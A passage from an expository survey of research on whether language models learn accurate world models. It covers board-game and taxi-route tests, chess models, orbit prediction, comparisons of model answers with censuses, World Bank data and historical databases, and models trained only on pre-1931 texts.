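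The comparison between the two versions is less controlled, because the random version trained on nearly 180 times as many games. But they learned different things. The researchers checked which squares affected each prediction and found that the random version relied almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal. The tournament version also relied on many others, as one would expect of a model that predicts good moves.

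### Why next-move accuracy can mislead

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a version of Connect-4 to show that a model can make legal moves almost all the time without learning anything about the game. Players drop discs into seven columns and continue until the whole board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, so that it can contain any number from 0 to 1,000. The share of positions with no full column is

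$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7\approx 0.993$$

A program that picks columns at random without looking at the board is therefore certain to move legally in more than 99% of positions.

A better test checks longer sequences of moves. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, implies that for any two truly different states of such a game, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. That sequence may be long, as two nearly empty Connect-4 boards allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up on one of them.

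Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests. The compression test takes two different sequences that lead to the same state and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks that the model allows different continuations where it should. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other, and let $A$ be the set of continuations that the model allows after the first sequence but not after the second. One of the distinction scores, called recall, is the share of $B$ that the model gets right:

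$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}$$

The random Connect-4 program scores zero, because it allows every continuation after every sequence.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The researchers applied these tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions between them. One model trained on the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. A second trained on routes that were shortest after the researchers added imaginary traffic delays, and a third on random walks through the streets.

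All three models nearly always chose legal turns, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest. The other tests gave very different results. The detour columns show how many routes were valid when a program replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Number | Location read correctly by a probe | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% of turns replaced | Valid with 10% replaced |
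|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Someone taking the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so the first two sets of routes contain very little about what to do after one. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when the program replaced three quarters of its turns. It had more training data than the other models, and the shortest-path model was also much smaller. But the model trained on routes with traffic did no better than the shortest-path model, even though it was as large as the random-walk model and had ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model. The kind of route therefore seems to have mattered as well as the amount of data.

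Vafa and colleagues repeated the comparison with the two versions of Othello-GPT. The random version scored 0.98 on compression, and the tournament version scored 0.00. When a program replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random version's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the tournament version's.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each taxi model's directions, using a program that invented streets only when no real ones fit a route. Even for the random-walk model, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's, the map looked much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had an incoherent map and was not just making occasional mistakes.

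Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) have since undermined that conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*, finding an accurate map inside the same random-walk model. Probing identified nearly every intersection. When they inserted the internal pattern for an intersection and gave the model a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They could also make the model act as if the taxi were somewhere else.

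The model's mistakes came mainly from failing to keep track of its position on this map. A random walk tends to stay near its starting point, so training routes began only about 9 moves from their destinations, while the routes used to draw the map typically began 32 moves away. The taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go in 0.1% of training situations and 5.4% of test situations. In these situations, the model's signal for its current position weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the right signal or removing the interference prevented many of the illegal turns.

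The random walks were therefore a skewed record too, because they covered the streets well but contained few long journeys. The compression test was also partly measuring errors that arose after the model had located the taxi. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had located the taxi correctly at the end of every route, including those in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Its errors came later, in the continuations. This analysis covered only the random-walk model, so it doesn't show that the models trained on shortest routes had accurate maps too.

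What a model learns depends on both the record and the training method. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. Without any new data, this made the models' internal representations more compact than ordinary training did, and improved their results on tests of world modelling, reasoning and planning.

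### Chess against opponents that look for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested chess models by playing against them. Every opponent moved legally, and the model failed if it made an illegal move or ended the game too early. One opponent moved at random, and another played the legal move to which the model gave the highest probability. Others chose the legal move with the lowest probability, or the one that made a probe least accurate at reading the board. The most effective opponent looked one move ahead and chose moves after which the model gave some illegal reply a high probability.

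The researchers trained 24 models, using six collections of games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, those trained on the largest collections moved legally at least 99.7% of the time. But all 24 were unsound, meaning that each would break the rules after some legal sequence of moves. The opponent that looked ahead made the model trained on 10 million random games fail 97% of the time.

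The results against the random opponent are surprising because earlier work had found random games better for learning rules. The table shows these results for models trained the usual way, by predicting the next move. Millionbase contains high-quality games. In the Stockfish games, that superhuman chess program plays other programs, and Lichess is a website where people play each other.

| Training games | All failures | Illegal move | Ended the game wrongly | Average length after the opening |
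|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 79.0 moves |
| Random, 2 million | 85.4% | 29.8% | 35.6% | 92.9 moves |
| Random, 10 million | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 106.5 moves |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 65.4 moves |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 51.8 moves |
| Lichess, 16 million | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 50.4 moves |

The Lichess model failed far less often than the model trained on 10 million random games, but its games were also half as long, which gave it fewer chances to fail. It had learned from people who were trying to win, and a good player presumably beats a random one quickly. The other model had learned to move at random, so its games lasted longer. Many models also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit for games in the training sets. These long games probably explain most of the failures that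 the table's two categories don't cover.

If we count only illegal moves, the gap shrinks from 67.3% versus 10.7% to 9.3% versus 4.9%. Each model made about half the moves in its games. Dividing the illegal moves by that number gives slightly under two per thousand for both models, so the Lichess model no longer has an advantage in knowing the rules.

Results from another training method support this explanation. Balogh and Jelasity used the rules of chess to train some models to give every legal move an equal chance, regardless of which move the player had chosen. This training does not favor good moves over bad ones. When a model trained this way on the Lichess positions played the random opponent, its games lasted 131.7 moves on average and its failure rate rose to 91.4%. Still, only about two in every thousand of its moves were illegal.

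Every test game also began with an opening from the model's own training set, so each model started from familiar positions. When the researchers started the Lichess model from random openings instead, its failure rate against the random opponent rose to 24.4% after 20 moves, 36.0% after 40 and 49.5% after 60. Random games still seem better for learning the rules when the training sets are the same size. The model trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 60.9% of games, compared with 72.4% for the Millionbase model, even though its games were longer.

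Against the opponent that played the model's own preferred moves, the Lichess model failed 28.7% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the model trained on 10 million random games. Most of the Lichess model's failures came from ending the game too early. About 70% of the Lichess games had stopped before the rules required it, usually because a player resigned or both agreed to a draw, so the model had learned when people stop playing rather than when the rules end a game.

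Balogh and Jelasity also questioned what board-state probes show. They trained one Lichess model together with a probe, which read almost every square correctly. When the opponent that tried to confuse the probe forced this model into an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the probe's version of the board in all but 2.3% of cases. They concluded that the board found by the probe had little effect on the model's moves.

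That seems to conflict with the Othello experiments, where changing the board did change the moves. One possible reason is that the chess probes read only the model's last layer, by which point the move may have been largely determined, whereas Li and colleagues began their edits in the middle layers. The chess result is good evidence against trusting a probe's accuracy by itself, but weaker evidence that the models made no use of a board in earlier layers.

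### Illegal moves and moves that nobody plays

A move may be missing from a collection of expert games because it is illegal or because it would lose the queen. Either way, a model that predicts expert play well will give it a probability close to zero. Balogh and Jelasity point out that training a model to predict the next move therefore doesn't let it distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

Suppose a position allows 20 legal moves and appears 200 times in a collection of random games. The chance that a particular legal move never follows it is $0.95^{200}$, or less than one in 28,000, so a missing move is almost certainly illegal. Suppose instead that experts reach the position 200 times, and one legal move is so bad that they play it only once in every 100,000 times they reach the position. That move has a 99.8% chance of being missing, so its absence is almost no evidence of whether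 it is legal.

A model that has learned from other positions how bishops move could infer that a terrible bishop move is legal. But if nobody ever plays the move, this inference wouldn't improve the model's predictions, so training does little to teach it the difference between illegal moves and legal moves that nobody plays. Blunders by weak players help more, because they show that bad moves are legal. This may be one advantage of the Lichess games, though the study didn't test it.

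The chess test doesn't measure this kind of knowledge either. A program that had memorised one legal reply to every position would be perfectly sound, even if it treated all other moves as impossible.

Ordinary text poses the same problem because it leaves out both impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, and events too obvious to mention, such as a wedding guest breathing. In chess, researchers can generate random games or supply the full list of legal moves, but outside games, nobody can produce a record in which every possible event is equally likely to appear.

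### Orbits without Newton's law

A model may not learn the rule a researcher has in mind even when the record is complete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, with every planet's position recorded at regular intervals. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

Newton's law says that the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is

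$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas. In one of them, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and didn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

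The task was partly unfair. A planet's mass is in the formula but has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits contained hardly any information about it. But the result was still nonsense for a model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths.

The same study found that Othello models mainly keep the distinctions that affect the next move. After further training to reproduce the board, the models often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

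Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits partly to how the model received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated label, so the model had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation with one planet, gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to make the models more stable.

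What the models learned then depended on how many past positions they were given. When a model was given only the last two, a linear probe could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999). Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity, and the force determines how that velocity changes. When a model was given 100 positions, the probe recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (about 0.998). What this model had learned was closer to Johannes Kepler's description of the shape of orbits, which came decades before Newton explained that shape.

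An ellipse correctly describes the orbit, so the second model had learned something true about the world, though not the law that the first study tested for. That model also predicted future positions more accurately than the model that represented forces, because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for better predictions would therefore have favoured the ellipse.

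## Model beliefs compared with censuses, statistics and history databases

The most direct way to check whether a model has learned how things are in a real country is to compare its answers with the counts of births, jobs, arrests and hospital visits made by governments and international bodies. Nobody knows as much about a real country as researchers know about the planets or board games they simulate to train models, where they know everything about the simulated world.

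A model may give a wrong answer because of thin coverage (people seldom wrote the fact down where the model could learn it), false coverage (what they wrote was mistaken or is now out of date), or poor recall (the model learned the fact but fails to recall it). A search tool can make up for thin coverage and poor recall if somebody has published the answer, but it will also find the pages that are wrong.

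### How common things are

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) takes true frequencies from ten large American datasets, including the Census Bureau's yearly survey, federal surveys of health, drug use and household finances, and official figures on degrees, occupations and arrests. Its tasks include 75 that relate an outcome to one characteristic, such as marijuana use by age, and 94 that combine two to five characteristics, such as diabetes by age, sex and income.

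They questioned the models in two ways. First, they asked "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". If "yes" got 0.01 and "no" got 0.03, they took the model's estimate to be 25%. Second, they asked for the probability directly and offered a choice of ranges, mostly five percentage points wide.

Let $D$ be the distance between the model's estimates and the true frequencies, and $D_0$ the same distance for a program that knows almost nothing. The score is

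$$100\times\max\left(1-\frac{D}{D_0},\ 0\right)$$

The ignorant program treats all answers as equally likely. In the tasks with several characteristics, it may instead always give the more common answer if that is closer to the truth.

| Tasks | Best average score when asked for an answer | Best average score when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| One characteristic | 22 | 41 |
| Two to five characteristics | 17 | 33 |

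The left-hand scores probably understate what the models had learned. If a quarter of 16-year-olds have used marijuana, "no" is the best guess about any one of them, and a model that always gives it may still have learned the true rate. The scoring is also strict when an outcome is rare. If 10% of a group has diabetes, always answering "no" is off by ten percentage points, so an estimate of 17.5% scores only 25 and one of 22.5% scores zero.

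A program that gave the overall rate of each outcome for every group would average 46 on the 63 tasks that Plečko and colleagues used to test OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. If they had scored the models against this program instead of the ignorant one, every model's score would have been close to zero. The other models they tested were open ones with at most 70 billion parameters, so newer and larger models may do considerably better.

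Plečko and colleagues point to a statistical result that the number of examples needed to learn a distribution grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. That may be part of the explanation, but the scores did not clearly fall as the tasks went from two characteristics to five. Coverage may also matter, since the models did best on arrests, census questions, degrees and occupations, and agencies publish the exact tables online for three of these four. However, a check found no sign that the models had memorised the questions.

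Another experiment removed the skew from the record. The researchers had a model write 2,500 short life stories based on respondents to the drug survey, and another 2,500 based on a health survey. One story describes a 22-year-old bookshop worker who has never smoked marijuana. Every story had to mention every listed fact, so the choice of facts didn't depend on what a writer found interesting. After further training on these stories, two small models improved on some tasks and got worse on others. A model doesn't automatically learn the right frequencies even from a fair record, though 2,500 stories is very little text compared with ordinary training data.

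Plečko and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again. The tasks concerned health insurance, smoking and marijuana use in groups such as women with a particular level of education. Few web pages are likely to state those rates. Someone would have to download the survey responses and calculate them, which the study did not ask the model to do.

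### Causes of death

The benchmark has no task on causes of death, though one would make a sharper test because people have counted both the deaths and the news coverage of them. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, has compared what Americans die from with what major news outlets report. Heart disease accounts for a far smaller share of coverage than of deaths, while homicide and terrorism account for a far larger one.

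A researcher could ask a model what share of deaths each cause accounts for and see which list the answers resemble. As before, write $p_i$ for the true share of cause $i$ and $q_i$ for its share of the coverage, and let $m_i$ be the model's estimate. The quantity

$$\frac{\log(m_i/p_i)}{\log(q_i/p_i)}$$

is 0 if the model matches the deaths and 1 if it matches the news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease causes 30% of deaths and gets 3% of the coverage. A model that estimates 10% would score 0.48, about halfway between the two.

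Even a score of 0 wouldn't show that the model had corrected for the habits of journalists. It might have learned the statistic directly, since health agencies publish the death figures and many websites repeat that heart disease is a leading cause of death. A better test would use causes whose rates seldom appear in print, such as particular kinds of household accident. Another test would be to ask the model to write a thousand imaginary deaths and count the causes, which would show whether it uses the statistic when nobody asks for one.

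### Figures for rich and poor countries

The World Bank publishes the same statistics for nearly every country. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 of these statistics, including population, unemployment and access to electricity, in about 200 countries. If a model answered $a$ and the World Bank's figure was $b$, its error was

$$\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

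so a perfect answer has an error of 0, and a wildly wrong one has an error close to 1.

| Countries | Average error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

All 20 models did worse on some regions than on others. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich, and the 15 with the highest were all poor.

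This measure counts small absolute errors as large when the true number is small. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5, the same as for answering 20 tonnes instead of 10. Poor countries emit little, and carbon dioxide was among the statistics with the largest gaps, so the measure may exaggerate the problem. But the measure can't account for most of the problem, because when one model from the company Cohere could search the internet, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

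Search worked here because the answers were already online. That also makes the original errors puzzling, since the World Bank's tables cover Chad as fully as France. Moayeri and colleagues think these tables were probably in many models' training data. Some models cited the World Bank without being asked, but those answers were no more accurate than the rest. A likely explanation is that each figure appears once in a table, while journalists and textbook writers repeat the French figures much more often than the Chadian ones. Moayeri and colleagues didn't count these repetitions, and neither a country's population nor the size of its economy correlated strongly with the errors.

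Recent models still do much worse on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain and the United States. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health in Nigeria, and matching questions about the other two countries. In English, the three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, answered 66% to 79% of the British and American questions correctly but only 28% or 29% of the Nigerian ones. Although the paper concludes that scale doesn't help, these three models do know more about Nigeria than two small models that other developers had adapted to African languages, which got only 11% and 15% of the Nigerian questions right. The strongest models' lead over the small ones is much larger on the British and American questions.

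The gap depends on the kind of fact. On questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 answered 95.8% correctly for culture and 97.7% for politics, but 26.0% for statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the statistics are in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. But British and American statistics are published in tables too, so this explanation works only if people also repeat those figures in prose more often than they repeat African ones.

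Timing may also have played a part. Eighty-one of the 100 Nigerian questions draw on a 2025 report on a 2024 survey, so some models may have seen little or nothing about it in training. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, but only three of the questions use that census.

They also argue that the models had never learned the Nigerian figures. When they asked questions in Nigerian languages but requested answers in English, average accuracy changed by less than two points. This rules out the possibility that the models knew the answers but couldn't express them in Yorùbá. The models may still have learned the figures but failed to recall them in any language, a problem Calderon and colleagues found to be common among leading models in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*. Asking a model to pick the right figure from a list would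 test this better.

Wrong answers can give clues to what a model has learned. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) tested models on American states' income limits for public health insurance. The models got the limits for parents right only 21% to 28% of the time, and many of their wrong answers had been correct in an earlier year. Others were a different state's limit. For example, when asked about pregnant women in Louisiana, a GPT model gave Maryland's limit of 259% of the poverty line. Answers matching another state's limit made up 12.7% of Claude's responses and 19.9% of GPT's, though some of the matches may be coincidences.

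An old limit is a case of false coverage, since the text was right when it was written but is wrong now. The Maryland figure looks more like a failure of recall, because the model had learned a correct number but attached it to the wrong state. A current official page would correct both errors if the model found it and used it instead of what it had learned.

Checking models against reference works is a weaker test. *ListQA* (2026) also found that models did worst on Africa and Asia, but its questions come from Wikipedia, so it measures how well models reproduce part of the record.

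### How much text a fact needs

All this suggests that a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often people repeat it. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the number of training documents that mention the question's subject, according to *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026).

Smith and colleagues added the size of the model to this picture. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad fields with millions of publications to topics with fewer than 50. A program looked up each reference in bibliographic databases and gave it a score between 0 and 1, depending on whether details such as the title, authors and year were right. For 16 models of known size, the researchers fitted the formula

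$$\text{quality}=\sigma\big(\alpha\log_{10}P+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants chosen to fit the data. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Size and number of publications together accounted for 60% of the variation in the scores.

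The two terms add up, so a larger model can make up for thinner coverage. In a simpler linear version of the fit, ten times as many publications raised the score by 0.08, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.22 within the Llama family. Smith and colleagues suggest that a network stores facts in overlapping patterns that interfere with one another, that repetition strengthens a fact's pattern, and that more parameters reduce the interference. Their results fit this account but don't prove it.

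If they are right, thin coverage and poor recall are partly linked. When a figure appears only twice in the training text, the model may learn it too weakly to recall it when asked an ordinary question, though a more helpful question might still elicit it.

The number of publications only roughly indicates the amount of training text, and a large field also has more famous papers for a model to cite. Training text can also cover a subject at length but say little about a particular fact. Afolabi and colleagues found that the models were about equally accurate on the United States (50.2%) and Britain (49.2%), even though people write far more about the United States. Most of that extra text presumably isn't about fertility rates or census methods.

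### Rankings of places

Other questions about places have no official answer. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in the spring of 2025. Each question compared two places in one of 311 ways, such as which was safer, friendlier or smellier, or which had better bread. The researchers told the model to name one of the two places and nothing else.

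The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost one if the model rejected it both times, and otherwise kept the same score. For 197 countries, this took 38,612 questions per comparison, and a country's total could range from −196 to 196.

Some of these comparisons can be right or wrong, and others can't.

| Question | What could settle it |
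|---|---|
| Which country has the fastest-growing tech sector? | Economic statistics, after agreeing on what counts as tech |
| Which country is safer? | Rates of murder, robbery and accidents, though people may weigh these differently |
| Which US state has a happier population? | Surveys that ask people how happy they are |
| Which country is smarter? | Nothing agreed, since test scores also reflect schooling |
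| Where are people more beautiful? | Nothing, although a poll could measure people's tastes |
| Which country has better vibes? | Nothing |

The model ranked rich countries highest for smartness and put most African countries in the lowest group. When asked where people were more beautiful in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, it favoured neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents. No measurement of beauty could show that these rankings are correct. They are evidence of what people have written, and probably also of how developers trained the model to answer.

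Kerche and colleagues didn't compare any of the rankings with outside statistics, even where these exist. They warn against reading the rankings as simply correct or incorrect. For example, the model ranked states on the Pacific coast and in New England as the happiest, and states in the Deep South as the least happy. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to replace happiness with things that are easier to count, such as income and life expectancy. Finding out whether the ranking is wrong would require comparing it with how happy residents say they are.

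The researchers also attribute many low rankings to a lack of text, especially in English. But thin coverage doesn't always harm a place's ranking. Iran ranked first for poetry, which they attribute to a few famous associations such as Rumi, while Western Sahara ranked last for musicians. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by counting what people had written about each country.

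It is also doubtful that the model held a settled opinion on all these matters. It gave the same answer 97% of the time when the researchers repeated a question, but it sometimes preferred one country to a second and the second to a third without preferring the first to the third. About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in ties or refusals. In ordinary use, ChatGPT answered a question about the best country in the world with a long list of possible criteria, so a ranking can depend heavily on the instruction to pick a winner.

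A search tool might correct the model about which country has more murders, but it would only find more opinions about which has better vibes.

### The past according to historians

Seshat, a database that historians, archaeologists and research assistants have compiled since 2011, is the nearest equivalent to a census of past societies. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues used about 36,000 of its entries, covering more than 600 societies, to test seven models in August 2024.

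Each question asked whether something, such as writing, existed in a particular society at a particular time. The model chose from "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The two "inferred" answers mean that direct evidence is sparse or lacking and scholars relied on indirect evidence. The correct answer therefore depended on how good the evidence was as well as what it indicated.

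Hauser and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each of the four correct answers and averaged the results, so that a model couldn't do well by always choosing the most common one. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4-Turbo did best with 46.0%, and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 33.6%. On the entries that scholars had marked simply as present or absent, where guessing would score 50%, the best result was 63.2%.

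| Period or region | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55.3% | 40.7% |
| 1000–500 BCE | 45.6% | 44.2% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% |

Thin coverage could explain the low scores for Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa, but not the results by period. People have written far more about the last five centuries than about the Neolithic, yet the models' accuracy generally declined towards the present. Hauser and colleagues suggest that this is because recent societies are more complex. Early societies are also easier to guess about. Someone who has never heard of a particular farming village in 7000 BCE can still answer that it had no writing and no courts. Averaging over the four answers removes the advantage of always saying "absent", but knowing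 what such villages were generally like still helps.

Europe's middling score is surprising for the same reason, but it may partly reflect how scholars built the Seshat database. They relied mainly on English-language publications, and they expect the test to become harder for regions such as Latin America, China and Egypt as they add scholarship in other languages. A model trained largely on English text may now be doing well on Latin America because Seshat's contributors used the same books.

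For this reason Seshat, which scholars compiled from other records, shares the gaps in those records and is not an independent measurement in the way that a health survey is. Experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 entries, and the team expected review to change fewer than 5% of the rest. But no review can recover a practice that left no trace, and if historians have wrongly inferred that a society had no courts, a model will lose points on the test for giving the correct answer.

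## Language models trained only on old texts

The historians behind Seshat knew how the past had turned out, and so did many of the writers whose books trained today's models. If an ordinary model generates the claim that people in 1913 feared a war, the claim may come from something written in 1990. Historical language models, also called vintage models, avoid this problem by training only on text from before a chosen date. Everything they learn comes from print that survived, was scanned and could be read by software. If such a model generated a fact that nobody had written down by its cutoff date, it couldn't have copied that fact from its training text.

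### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest vintage model they knew of, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that date because works published before it are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages.

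The twin did better on standard tests, partly because some questions were about things that didn't exist in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models were about equally good at core language and number skills. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from badly transcribed text and from differences in the subjects that old print and the web cover.

Modern wording can also put a vintage model at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a similar model, TypewriterLM. They rewrote about 2,000 test questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of around 1800. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40% and talkie's hardly changed.

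### What transcription loses

Texts from 1930 were published on paper, so software has to read them from scans, and it can misread them. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software read "Emerald City" as "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues compared models trained on machine-read text with models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. For the same amount of computation, learning from the machine-read text was only 30% as efficient as learning from the transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

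A study of Polish print suggests that such errors are not random, so more text may not make up for them. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, collected 3.1 billion words published between 1800 and 1918, and tried to correct 20 short scanned passages by hand. In 11, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other nine were beyond repair, because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns or inserted part of another article. The sample is small, but a novel printed in a single column presumably has fewer of these errors than a newspaper page.

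Cleaning can also skew the text. Kocur's program deleted lines in which too few of the words consisted of letters. These made up about 10% of the lines but contained 52% of all the digits, so the program thinned out tables and price lists. A model trained on the remaining text will have seen fewer records of what bread cost, though still plenty of complaints about its price.

Newer software uses a vision-language model to read scans more accurately. But Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents, so they are developing their own.

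### Keeping later facts out

The Polish project produced three models, also called Wieszcz-XIX. Researchers in Zurich developed another family, Ranke-4B, and explain their approach in *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth).

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text | Cutoff | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | English print of many kinds |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | English, 98% of it from Harvard Library's book collection |
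| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | Texts available before each cutoff |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Up to 349 million | 6.7 billion | 1918 | Polish, mostly periodicals, 79% from one digital library |

Later facts still get into the training data. talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues used a filter to find anachronistic documents, but it missed some. Later text can get in when a modern book is misdated in a catalogue or an old book has a new introduction.

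Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information into their own models to library catalogues, which may date every volume in a series to the year the series began. TypewriterLM probably learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 from a report on American minerals, in a series that began in 1882. An earlier version probably learned of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789.

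Kocur searched the Polish collection for words and dates that seemed too recent for the texts. The name Hitler appeared in 331 documents before the clean-up and in none afterwards. But many of the suspicious words and dates were genuine. Stalin was a surname in the press of 1914, and a loan made in 1908 was due to end in 1968. Kocur removed about 2.5% of the text, including some duplicates, and estimates that 0.04% to 0.38% of the rest is known to be, or could be, later writing from one of the two sources.

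Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Talkie's developers began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used Claude models to judge its answers and chat with it. After this training, an early version answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each training answer to words from an old source passage and a short list of words like "the" and "this".

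A test of both knowledge and leaks covered 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the last few centuries. A model had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. talkie's chat version did this for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. No model succeeded on more than 0.1% of events after its cutoff. A low leak rate means little when a model can answer few questions about events before its cutoff, so the result is more reassuring for talkie. The test also favours events that still seem important today, so it could miss a 1913 model's detailed knowledge of a scandal that Wikipedia's editors left out.

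Göttlich and colleagues report that models like Ranke-4B reproduce the beliefs of a period more reliably, but their article gives no scores.

### Writing like someone from the period

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions drawn from 187 texts to test whether models can answer as a particular kind of writer would have between 1831 and 1930. One question is how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model has to answer as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The real historian wrote that Indians had founded the Hindu College well before Macaulay intervened. One wrong answer, which credits Macaulay, comes from an 1882 colonial government report.

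The researchers checked whether a model gave the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, and they also had models write answers for another model to judge. Scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

| Type of question | talkie, choosing by probability | Modern twin, choosing by probability | talkie's chat version, own answers | GPT-6 Astra, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a text | 39.5 | 18.2 | 6.3 | 93.0 |
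| Writing a passage to fit a context | 24.9 | 13.6 | 32.9 | 71.4 |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 96.1 |

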